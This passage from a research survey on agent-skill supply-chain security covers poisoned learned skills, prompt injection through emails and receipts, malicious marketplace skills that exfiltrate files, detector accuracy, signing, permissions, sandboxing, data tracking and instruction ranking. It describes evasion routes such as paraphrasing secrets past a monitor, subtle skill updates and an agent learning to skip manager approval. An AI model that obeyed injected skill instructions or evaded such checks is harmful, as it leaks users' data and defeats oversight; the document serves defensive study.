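Zep's service links each part of a skill to the events that support it. If someone deletes a record, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and the service then schedules a repair. This directly addresses the deletion problem in *SkillJack*, but it may miss newer skills that derive from a bad one. If a bad skill guided later tasks and the service learned new skills from those tasks, the new skills would cite the later tasks and not the deleted record.

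These controls are plausible, but there is little evidence of how well they resist attack. Chalef and colleagues list poisoned outcomes and planted instructions among the threats they considered, but their experiments measure whether skills help weaker models complete tasks. The skills improved results by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on the main benchmarks.

A system that records where its evidence came from can also require each lesson to have independent support. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* tested a rule that accepts a lesson only if it comes from at least three users, no single source supplies most of the evidence, and the wording isn't too repetitive. In a small test, the rule blocked all 25 poisoned skills and accepted the one honest example. One honest example is too few to establish a false positive rate, and an attacker could try to evade the rule by opening several accounts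 and varying the wording.

Such a rule would also stop an agent from learning rare procedures. Zep instead lets a skill be based on one successful attempt, but applies stricter checks and ranks the skill lower in search results. Someone or something other than the agent, such as an authorised person or a registered testing tool, must verify the success. That should stop an attacker from passing off a failed task as a success, but it wouldn't stop one who selects genuine successes.

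### Separating users' records

If each user's records shape only that user's skills, a stranger who submits tasks can't affect anyone else. Luo and colleagues note that the attacker would then need temporary access to the victim's account. But users also can't benefit from one another's experience, and sharing that experience is the whole purpose of a system like SkillClaw.

Separation also does not protect against a hostile email that the victim's agent reads. Instructions in the email could affect the current task through indirect prompt injection, and the record of that task would go into the victim's own pool.

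An attacker's access depends partly on how a product separates its stores of records and skills. Zep keeps a separate store for each deployed agent, and a person has to approve any sharing between stores. But one customer-service agent may serve thousands of customers. If their conversations all feed the same store, each customer has the access that Luo and colleagues gave their attacker, although an attack would still have to get past Zep's verification and scanning.

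### Holding new skills for approval

Wu and colleagues propose keeping agent-written skills in quarantine, where agents can't find them in later tasks until a curator has approved and signed them. They prove that an unapproved skill has almost no chance of spreading, whichever model the agent uses, as long as the agent can't forge the signature and the curator controls admission.

Quarantining new skills when the agent saves them wouldn't stop harmful code from running before then, so the agent also needs a sandbox while it works. In the same study, a filter that rejected malicious skills when the agent tried to save them kept them all out of the library, but the harmful code had already run in 49 of the 153 tasks because the agent used each new tool before saving it.

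Approval also depends on the curator spotting the problem, which is easier when the system has kept the examples behind each rule. A rule to skip a manager's approval for routine expenses might look sensible on its own, but a curator who could see that all the examples were small claims would have a reason to add a spending limit.

Someone also has to review each skill, and the agent can't use what it has learned until they do. Zep made automatic approval the default for this reason, but customers can require a person to approve every skill, or only those that use certain tools. For an expense agent, requiring approval for any skill that can move money would be a reasonable compromise, though a skill that only changed the agent's advice would still be approved automatically.

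## How well can a skill be checked before it is installed?

In tests, the best automatic detectors find more than nine in ten malicious skills. They also flag many harmless ones, and because malicious skills are rare, most of their warnings in a real marketplace would be false alarms.

### What each kind of check can see

Suppose an expense-report skill sends a copy of every receipt to an outside server. A marketplace could find this out in five main ways.

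Pattern rules search the files for known signs of trouble, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast and need little computing power, but they detect only what somebody has written a rule for. A plain-English instruction in SKILL.md for the agent to send the receipts may not match any rule.

Code analysis follows data through a script, in this case from the receipts folder to the network connection. It can work on a script that resembles no known malware, but it doesn't cover the prose in the skill.

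A language model can read a skill's prose and code together and compare them with the skill's stated purpose, but its verdict may change between runs. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran four such detectors three times each on the same skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gave different verdicts across runs for 64.3% of the skills in one real-world set.

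A trial run executes the skill in isolation and records which files it opens and what it connects to. It shows real behaviour, but only from that run. Pandey and colleagues both read and ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills. Reading flagged 303 as threats, running flagged 44, and both methods flagged only 11 of the same skills.

Human reviewers can consider whether the accounts department would want the receipts sent there, but they are slow, and experts disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95.

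*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) measured how well some of these checks work in combination. A language model that read only the skills' contents flagged 21 harmless skills. Adding evidence from static analysis, which examines files without running them, cut that to three, but the model then found only 35% of the malicious skills. With evidence from a trial run instead, it found 79%. With both, it found 85% and flagged five harmless skills.

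### Why a low false positive rate matters

Suppose that 1 skill in 500 is malicious, which is close to the lower counts from real marketplaces. A detector catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills:

- 200 skills are malicious, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- 99,800 skills are harmless, and the detector flags 1,996 of them.

Only 180 of the 2,176 alarms are right, or about 8%. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

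share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every malicious skill would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18%, or one false alarm per 550 harmless skills.

The answer also depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Just after the mass upload of January 2026, Koi found that almost 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. At that rate, 86% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct. Blocking every flagged skill might be sensible during a campaign like that one but unworkable a few months later if malicious skills have become rarer.

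### How detectors perform

Detector tests often use roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, which hides this problem. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo and colleagues tested 12 detector configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven data sets. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a small language model trained to classify SKILL.md files and reports results on 9,740 labelled skills. The last column of the table shows these results recalculated for a marketplace where 1 skill in 500 is malicious.

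| Detector | Tested by | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that would be right at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
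| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| *SkillScreen* | *SkillScreen* | 95.6% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

VirusTotal's 30% false positive rate understates how often it flags harmless skills. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from ClawHub, which already screens with VirusTotal, so skills it would flag were less likely to be in the sample. The other detectors' false positive rates may be higher in this sample than they would be for typical skills, because the sample consisted of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, and Pandey and colleagues found that popular skills tend to do more powerful things.

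The choice of malicious skills matters even more. On the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal's detection rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, because most of them deliver conventional malware. AI-Infra-Guard's rate falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. VirusTotal is therefore more useful against today's criminals than the table suggests, and less useful against attackers who rely on instructions alone. AI-Infra-Guard is also weaker against instructions, finding 74.8% of the attacks that used only prose and 99.2% of those that used code.

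A detector that does well on one collection of skills may do poorly on another. The best overall detector in Yang and colleagues' main test was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. With the same model, Qwen3.6, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills from a data set the researchers had not used before.

Yang and colleagues also examined why detectors fail. Detectors that used a language model had found the malicious content in most of the skills they missed, but rated it too mild or dismissed it. A model that is better at spotting such content wouldn't fix this by itself. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of the findings the researchers examined, concerned access to credentials or local settings. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it, which is how API keys are normally used.

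With GPT-5.4, improving the skill-vetter's instructions reduced false alarms in one test from 66 to about 9 of 150 harmless skills, and the detector also missed fewer malicious ones. That is still a false-alarm rate of 6%, far above the 0.18% at which half the alarms would be right.

Snyk's figures for its own scanner look much better. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner's most serious warnings caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular ones. But the confirmed skills came from those the scanner had already flagged, so the test is weak evidence of how many malicious skills it misses. And with no false alarms among 100 skills, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

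### A detector tested on live marketplaces

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a detector meant to raise few false alarms. A small language model reads the whole skill, and the detector measures the model's attention, the weight it gives each passage when working out what to do. A larger model then judges only the five passages with the most attention. The researchers set the threshold high enough that the detector flagged no harmless skills in their calibration data.

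Researchers used a detector to scan 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Two reviewers then examined 359 skills flagged by the detector or by a comparison method that read each skill in full.

| Reviewers' judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The reported precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 0.83 (131 of 158). This figure excludes the disputed skills and the security tools, which make up more than half of the 359 flagged skills. The reviewers agreed that 36% of the 359 were malicious. If every disputed skill were malicious too, the share would be 70%.

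Even the lowest of these figures is good for such a rare target, and 359 skills are few enough for two people to read. The tradeoff is that the detector misses attacks, and at the setting used for the scan, it found only 11 of 21 malicious skills in the laboratory test. A marketplace could use a detector like this to decide what to review first, but it couldn't treat unflagged skills as safe.

### How much do scanners agree?

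Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a pattern-based scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. Of those, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner, and 468 had flags from all three. The overlap between any two scanners was at most 10.4% of their combined flags. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair scored above 0.082.

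Some of this disagreement is useful, because the scanners measure different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 it classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace needs several kinds of check. It also needs a way to combine their results, since blocking every skill with any flag would remove half the catalogue.

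The language model that produced those verdicts was given the scanners' results, so its verdicts can't show which scanner was right. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output. The rates in the table are weighted to represent the 276 skills the sample was drawn from.

| ClawHub scanner | Flagged, among skills the reviewers would flag | Flagged, among skills they would pass |
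|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Pattern-based | 21.7% | 4.6% |

The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed. Their standard covered any skill that deserved a closer look, malicious or not, so these figures are not detection rates for malicious skills.

Scanners can overestimate danger when they check a skill without the project it belongs to. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that, of 27,111 skills on skills.sh, 8,402 were flagged by at least one of five scanners but only 33 by all five. They then took 2,887 flagged cases from GitHub and had a language model compare each skill with the surrounding project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

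This check costs about one cent per skill and probably removes many false alarms. But the 0.52% is based on whether projects look suspicious, so it could leave out a malicious skill that an attacker had added to a legitimate project. An attacker can also copy a real project to make a skill look as if it belongs there, as the attacker who impersonated Paperclip did.

### Malicious intent and excessive capability

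A skill that can read passwords and open network connections may be malicious or may be a normal tool for managing online accounts. Pandey and colleagues scored intent and capability separately. About 70% of the skills they studied had at least one capability with serious consequences if misused, and half could run shell commands. Only 5.4% were rated malicious or suspicious, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly tools for offensive security.

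Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest levels of exposure, which could do the most damage, the scanner judged 1,306 benign. The researchers work partly for the company that built the scanner, and they hadn't finished reviewing its threat verdicts. They read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged benign and found no missed threat, so it probably misjudged no more than about 2% of that group.

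A skill correctly judged benign can still be unsafe to install. If it has access to passwords and the network, a malicious email could exploit that access. Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing risky combinations of capabilities. They found 397 skills that combined access to credentials with outgoing network connections, few enough for people to read.

Rejecting skills because of their capabilities would be much less practical. In the ClawHub audit reports that Yang and colleagues collected, 45.8% of the skills had a recommendation from SkillSpector not to install them. Users who saw that warning on nearly half of all skills would soon learn to ignore it.

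### What is the skill supposed to do?

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's audit checks whether a skill's power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". This test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the skill should do. Guo and colleagues likewise argue that whether a skill is malicious usually depends on how its actions relate to its advertised task.

The skill format gives a reviewer little to compare a skill's actions with. The description is short and serves mainly to help an agent choose the skill. An expense-report skill's description might mention turning receipts into reports without saying whether the receipts may leave the computer. Sending them to an outside server could be theft or the normal way to reach the company's accounting service, and the code could be the same in both cases.

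A mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour is only weak evidence of malice, because honest authors also describe their skills badly. Yang and colleagues examined 345 false alarms about such mismatches. In 43% of them, the mismatch was real but the skill was harmless. The author had, for example, overstated the skill's features or requested broader permissions than it needed.

More precise descriptions would help with honest authors, but a malicious author can write a description that fits the attack. Etteib and colleagues found a skill described as collecting a project's configuration files and uploading them to "team shared storage". The description was accurate, and the uploaded files included the project's passwords and keys.

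The missing information has to come from someone other than the skill's author. A company could state which servers may receive its receipts and check every skill against that rule. A public marketplace can't do this for all its users, because companies may differ on whether receipts can be sent to a given server.

### What marketplaces require before publication

ClawHub now publishes an audit for each skill that combines SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and its own risk analysis. OpenClaw's *API and trust* lists possible outcomes including clean, suspicious, malicious and pending, and ClawHub can keep a release off its public installation pages. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, which AI-Infra-Guard can't currently inspect.

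It is unclear whether every skill must pass a check before anyone can install it. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, describe a process that checks skills before they enter the catalogue. Pandey and colleagues later found no such requirement in ClawHub's published policies.

According to an audit page from May (ClawHub, 2026), the marketplace's review does not execute the skill. At least at that time, the review therefore lacked a trial run, which was the addition that helped most in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the review's results as strong signals but not a guarantee.

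Of the catalogues covered here, OpenAI's has the clearest requirements: an identity check, a scan and a review. Vercel's skills.sh shows results from three outside scanners. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, skills.sh adds a skill to its catalogue when someone installs that skill with the registry's command-line tool, so the first users may get it before any check. Yang and colleagues list skillsmp as having no scanner, but Pandey and colleagues found that its policies include scanning.

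Companies can add their own check. Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a scan that runs whenever someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin. Claude reviews the contents and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. The scan can stop a skill before it runs inside the company, but it doesn't control what a public marketplace publishes.

### Which attackers can these checks stop?

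Checks before installation are best suited to catching attacks that use publishing access, because the attacker's text and code are in the package. They can still miss a backdoor in an embedded model, or skills that cause harm only when used together.

For attacks that rely on post-review access, a check before installation can only find ways the skill could be changed later. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. A warning about unfixed versions would apply to nearly all of these skills, so it would hardly help a reviewer choose between them.

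When an attacker has content-only access, checking a skill can at most find programming mistakes that a hostile email or receipt might exploit. A marketplace's checks don't apply to attacks through experience access, but the system that runs the agent can use the same methods to check the skills the agent writes.

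## Which defences work against which kind of access?

Verifying who supplied a skill and limiting what the agent can do after loading it can both work even when nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. Limits on the agent help against the widest range of attackers, because attackers often want the agent to take the same few actions, such as sending out a file, whether they use a malicious skill or a hostile email. But these limits can't stop the agent from performing a permitted action wrongly.

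### Signing and provenance

A valid signature shows who signed a skill and that nobody has changed it since. Publishers used to sign with a secret key that they kept for years and that a thief could steal. Sigstore, a signing service for ordinary software, removes the need for that key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate for signing. A public log records each signature. A thief who takes over the account can still sign skills, and the log will show the publisher's name.

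Two other kinds of record are common in ordinary software. SLSA, a set of supply-chain security levels, covers a program's source code and build process, and a software bill of materials lists the program's components. Signatures and these records don't show which registry delivered the package, so a company that wants employees to use only its own registry needs a separate check.

Skills have no standard equivalent of Sigstore, a system for signing software, though Bhardwaj listed one as future work in March 2026. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes how an agent could use signatures. At startup, before reading any outside material, the agent looks up each skill's signer on a locked list and rejects the skill if the signer isn't listed or the signature is invalid. The list also limits how sensitive a skill each person may sign, so a company could let a contractor sign a formatting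 skill but not one that handles payroll.

Li and colleagues argue that tying skill names to verified publishers would prevent lookalike names and make it harder to hijack a repository, without any change to the skill format. However, someone would have to maintain the list of signers, and skills by unknown authors would stop working. Signing does not protect against a malicious email, which, as *SoK* (2026) points out, bypasses every check on the skill because the skill itself is not malicious.

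### Permission lists that bind

The `allowed-tools` field doesn't restrict a skill, and it can make users less safe because pre-approving a tool removes its confirmation prompts. Pandey and colleagues found that 304 of the 770 skills that used the field pre-approved tools they didn't seem to need. The field also can't specify access to passwords.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which each skill comes with a list of permissions and the product blocks any action outside it. Because a single shell command can do many things, a second model first reads the command and any script it runs, and works out which permissions they need.

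The researchers ran 50 skills from the Skill-Inject test set in three agents, for 150 runs of each kind of attack with the list and 150 without it. Attacks that blended into the skill's normal work succeeded in 53 runs without the list and 31 with it (35.3% and 20.7%). Blunt attacks succeeded in 55 runs without it and 27 with it (36.7% and 18.0%). In Codex, the list reduced the success rate of blended attacks from 24% to 6%, but in Gemini CLI they still succeeded in 54% of runs with the list.

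Agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks with the list, compared with 108 without it. All eight lost tasks were in Codex, where runs also took nearly twice as long. Token use rose by about a quarter on average.

The set-up favoured the defence because the researchers wrote each permission list themselves from the clean version of the skill. A malicious publisher would write their own list and could include network access. The set-up also put the defence at a disadvantage, because the researchers approved every permission on the list, including some that a real user might have refused.

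General permissions also don't separate good uses from bad ones. When *RuntimeTickets* tested SkillGuard on Claude Code, every malicious transfer the agent attempted got through, because SkillGuard checked whether the skill could send data but not where the data was going. The test seems to have been small, since all its attack rates are multiples of one-ninth. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that permissions should depend on the user's current task, because even an honest skill may do more than the task requires.

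### Isolating files and the network

A sandbox limits what a skill's scripts can reach, whatever their author intended. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a GIF-making skill that downloaded and ran ransomware, according to Li and colleagues. A sandbox with no network connection and access only to a folder of images would have blocked the download and protected the user's other files.

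How tightly a sandbox can restrict a skill without breaking it depends on what the skill needs. A GIF maker can work in a closed sandbox. A skill that edits documents throughout a project needs access to most of the project's files, and one that submits expense reports needs the network. Products can allow connections only to approved addresses, but an attacker may be able to use one of those addresses.

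*RuntimeTickets* compared a fixed list of approved addresses with a check tailored to each task. For the tailored check, whoever runs the agent states before it starts who should receive the result, what kind of file it should be and how much may be sent. A language model links these conditions to the skill's text, but ordinary code enforces them on every outgoing transfer. For an expense report, the conditions might allow one transfer of one correctly formatted report to the accounting service.

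| Network control | Attempted malicious transfers that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list of addresses | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| Check for each task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed list failed mainly because some attacks used an address it already allowed, including the one meant for the task's own result. The task-specific check stopped these transfers, either because it couldn't read the file being sent or because the agent had already made its one permitted delivery. Harmless runs delivered their result about as often with the check (68.4%) as without it (66.7%).

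These are excellent results for tasks that end with one delivery to a known recipient. An agent researching a topic on the web has no single recipient, and its conditions would be much harder to state in advance. The check would also miss stolen data inside a correctly formatted report. It covers only the network, so it wouldn't catch a command that deletes local files.

### Five checkpoints in one study

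Badhe and colleagues tested defences at five stages of a skill's lifecycle, starting from 327 real skills from skillsmp. The table gives the results. For searches, the no-defence figures come from attacks improved with the help of a language model.

| Checkpoint | Attacks tested | Success without the defence | Success with it | Effect on harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to the marketplace | 35 malicious skills | 100% | 7.9% | Rejected 2 of 10 |
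| Search | 440 queries for each of 4 attacks | 37.7–91.8% | 0–26.6% | A suitable skill made the shortlist for 6.1% of queries, down from 40.9–63.9% |
| Choice from the shortlist | 149–385 queries for each of 5 attacks | 4.7–45.6% | 0–8.7% | Not reported |
| Updates | 100 malicious updates | 100% | 0% | Flagged 37 or 5 of 100, depending on the threshold |
| Use | 250 workflows | 100% | 20% | Not reported |

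The admission check has two parts. Fixed rules verify the signature, publisher, version and file hash, and look for a few risky code patterns. A language model then compares the skill's description with its permissions and instructions. The rules alone admitted 52.9% of the malicious skills, the model alone admitted 42.9%, and the two together admitted 7.9%, so they catch different attacks. The paper doesn't explain the 7.9%, which isn't a whole number of skills out of 35 (two would be 5.7% and three would be 8.6%).

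The check rejected two of the ten harmless skills, both poorly described tools that asked to run shell commands. The researchers had chosen to include two such tools, so the 20% rejection rate partly reflects their choice of examples. With so few skills, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The search defence is unusable as tested. It stopped two of the four attacks completely, but it also rejected 158 of the 177 harmless skills in the search test, mostly because the filter treated ordinary words in their instructions as suspicious.

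Cleaning up descriptions before the agent chooses a skill worked better. A language model removed endorsements and rewrote each description in neutral terms. This reduced successful attacks using fake endorsements from 68 to 13 of 149 choices, and those using false claims about safety or speed from 105 to 0 of 385. The other three attacks rarely worked even without this defence. Their successes fell from 20 to 10 of 176 for understated permissions, from 16 to 4 of 162 for copied descriptions, and from 9 to 7 of 192 for direct orders to the agent.

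The update check compares each new version with the old one. It caught 80 of the 100 malicious updates through simple differences: a new publisher, an unapproved library, or additional permissions or tools. The other 20 changed only the instructions. To catch these, the check scores how similar the old and new instructions are and flags any update that scores below a threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Malicious updates caught | Harmless updates flagged |
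|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| 0.75 | 100 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| 0.70 | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 0.65 | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The malicious rewrites were so drastic that none scored above 0.46, so any threshold above that would have caught them all. An attacker who changed a single web address would leave the score close to 1, so a lower threshold could miss the change. The check also caught impostors because the publisher's name had changed, but the name would stay the same if a thief used the real publisher's account.

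If each update independently had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, a skill with 12 updates a year would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year. At a 37% false positive rate, the chance would be 99.6%. Ordinary updates might trigger fewer false alarms, since the harmless updates in the test were heavy rewrites by a language model.

For the fifth experiment, the researchers built a monitor that marks data from sensitive files, follows the marked text from tool to tool, and blocks any attempt to send it out. It also blocks unapproved deletions. They tested it on five kinds of attack, with 50 workflows for each. The monitor stopped every attack of four kinds, but none of the 50 in which the model paraphrased the sensitive data before sending it. The overall figure of 80% therefore depends on the test having equal numbers of each kind of attack.

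All the language-model checks and the agent that chose the skills used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a trick that fooled one might fool the other. The fifth experiment used four simulated tools in a fixed sequence, which explains why every attack succeeded without the monitor. The study tested each checkpoint separately and did not include an attacker who adapted to all of them.

### Tracking sensitive data

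The 50 missed attacks show why it is difficult to track data through language models. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next. But when a language model reads a salary list and writes "the finance team earns more than average", the sentence reveals information from the list without copying any of its text.

A cautious system can treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as if it might contain that secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more selective system, which keeps a list of every protected record the agent has read. When the agent tries to share something, a checker compares the outgoing text with all those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Since the checker has the original records, it can look for paraphrases as well as copies. This targets the gap that Badhe and colleagues found, but it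 wasn't tested on their 50 cases.

Tracking can also stop untrusted material from controlling important actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems that do this. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data the agent reads, so text in a document has limited influence on what the agent does next. Fides labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. With such a system, a company could require that the bank account for a reimbursement come from its staff records, not from a receipt.

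*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods slow agents down substantially. If labels are too broad, an agent that has read one confidential file might also be unable to send anything afterwards. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the loss of usefulness in a system of several agents depends heavily on how the agents are arranged and which ones hold the sensitive tools. Its analysis did not use a language model, so it describes the designs and not how real agents behave in them.

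### Asking a person

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a folder. It can stop an attack from any source, as long as the person can see what is about to happen.

Approval prompts and products that check only the agent's own actions often can't catch a malicious script. If a script sends out a file, such a product detects the command that started the script but not the transfer. An approval prompt shows the user something like "run fill_form.py", which looks the same whether or not the script is malicious. Li and colleagues describe a February 2026 demonstration by Mitiga Labs, a security research group, which published a fake testing skill that copied a developer's whole codebase to an outside server. The attack took four interactions with the user, none of which revealed the copying.

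The experiments above provide little evidence of how well people would judge approval requests, because Pan and colleagues approved every listed permission automatically, and Badhe and colleagues blocked unapproved deletions without asking anyone. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings and stop paying attention to them. A product should therefore ask for approval rarely, and show the recipient and the file instead of the name of a script.

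### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order: the system prompt comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages and documents. The model starts with every possible response and works down the list. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that the next instruction allows, then

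new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* otherwise

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it.

To train GPT-5-Mini this way, the researchers had another model write conflicting low-ranked instructions and keep revising them to defeat the current version. A short program then graded each response. Averaged over 16 tests, the share of conflicts the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still worked. In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66% after the training.

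Training a model to put higher-ranked instructions first suits content-only attacks. For example, a product can tell the model never to follow instructions in a receipt, so any instruction there conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. The user loses nothing, because a receipt is supposed to contain only data.

The same rule would disable every skill. The product has to tell the model to follow SKILL.md, so a malicious instruction there has the product's endorsement. It also may not conflict with any other instruction. If the user asks for an expense report and the skill adds a step that uploads a "backup copy", the agent can do both, and the formula keeps both instructions. Li and colleagues therefore say that ranking does not apply to malicious skills.

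An explicit prohibition in the system prompt can create a conflict with a malicious skill's instructions. Fujinuma and colleagues added 48 security rules to the system prompt of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and the agent attempted the malicious action in 26.6% of cases, down from 36.0%. When the prompt named the exact attack, which no real defender could do, the rate was still 23.0%. The rules didn't reduce the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed, so they are worth having, but a second model that cleaned each skill before the agent read it worked much better.

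Some products deliver SKILL.md as tool output, which the agent gives the lowest priority. Enforcing that priority more strictly could then make the agent ignore benign skills as well as malicious ones. The product could exempt skills to avoid this, but the exemption would also cover malicious skills.

### What products enforce by default

The skill standard leaves protection to each product. The Claude API blocks skills from accessing the network, Gemini CLI prompts the user before each skill activation, and Codex now verifies pinned plugins. Claude Code has added modes that isolate files and the network, but Li and colleagues note that users have to turn them on. By default, Claude Code relies mainly on permission prompts.

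Without extra protection, OpenClaw seems to be the weakest of these products. *RuntimeTickets* cites a test in which OpenClaw resisted an average of 17% of attempts to escape its sandbox.

Companies can set stricter rules by keeping a skill separate from the authority to act, as *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends. What the skill may do then depends on the product's policy, and the skill's own list of permissions is only a request. In Claude Code, for example, a company can choose skills and tools separately for a subagent, a helper that handles part of a task. Someone has to update the policy whenever the skill's needs change.

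### The defences by access class

In the table, "tested" means one of the experiments above measured the combination, whether or not the defence worked well. "Argued" means there is good reason to expect some benefit, and "inapplicable" means the attack doesn't involve anything the defence controls.

| Access class | Signing | Binding permissions | Isolation | Data tracking | Human approval | Instruction ranking |
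|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Argued | Tested | Tested | Tested | Argued | Tested |
| Publishing with an embedded model | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Inapplicable |
| Post-review | Tested | Tested | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Content-only | Inapplicable | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Tested |
| Experience | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Inapplicable |

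Signing helps against malicious publishers only when they impersonate someone else, and against embedded models only when someone has tampered with a known developer's model. For skills that agents write themselves, signing depends on a curator who signs each skill before it leaves quarantine.

For publishing access, "tested" under ranking refers to the security rules in the system prompt, which helped only modestly. Ranking might help more against attackers who change an outside page after review, since a product can treat the page as data. It does nothing against a backdoored model, where there is no instruction to rank, or against a poisoned record once the system has turned it into a skill.

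Isolation probably works against content-only attackers, though this is untested. The network check in *RuntimeTickets* depends only on the transfer, not on the text that caused it, so it should block a forbidden transfer whether the instruction came from a skill or an email.

### The expense-report skill with every defence in place

Suppose a company signs the expense-report skill and pins its currency library. The skill can read only the receipts folder and send only one report, in the right format, to the accounting service. The company has also trained its agent's model to ignore instructions in receipts.

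With these measures, a malicious version of the skill or the currency library couldn't send the employee's passwords to a stranger. A receipt that told the agent to email the whole folder to someone would probably fail too, because the model should ignore the instruction and, if it didn't, the network check would block the transfer.

In the remaining attacks, the agent sends a normal-looking, correctly formatted report to the right place. A malicious publisher could have the skill add a little to each mileage claim. An embedded model could label certain personal purchases as business expenses, and a compromised exchange-rate service could return false rates. A person could catch the error by comparing the report with the receipts, but that is much of the work the skill was meant to save.

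A false total on a receipt would get through as well. The agent is supposed to take the total from the receipt, so data tracking can't forbid it. A model that ignores injected instructions would still accept the total, because the receipt contains no such instructions. This is ordinary expense fraud, which companies already fight with spot checks and card records.

If the agent has learned from past reports to skip the manager's approval, it still uses only allowed files and addresses. The company could guard against this outside the agent by having the accounting service reject any large claim that a manager hasn't approved. That rule would hold whichever skill the agent had loaded and whoever had written it.
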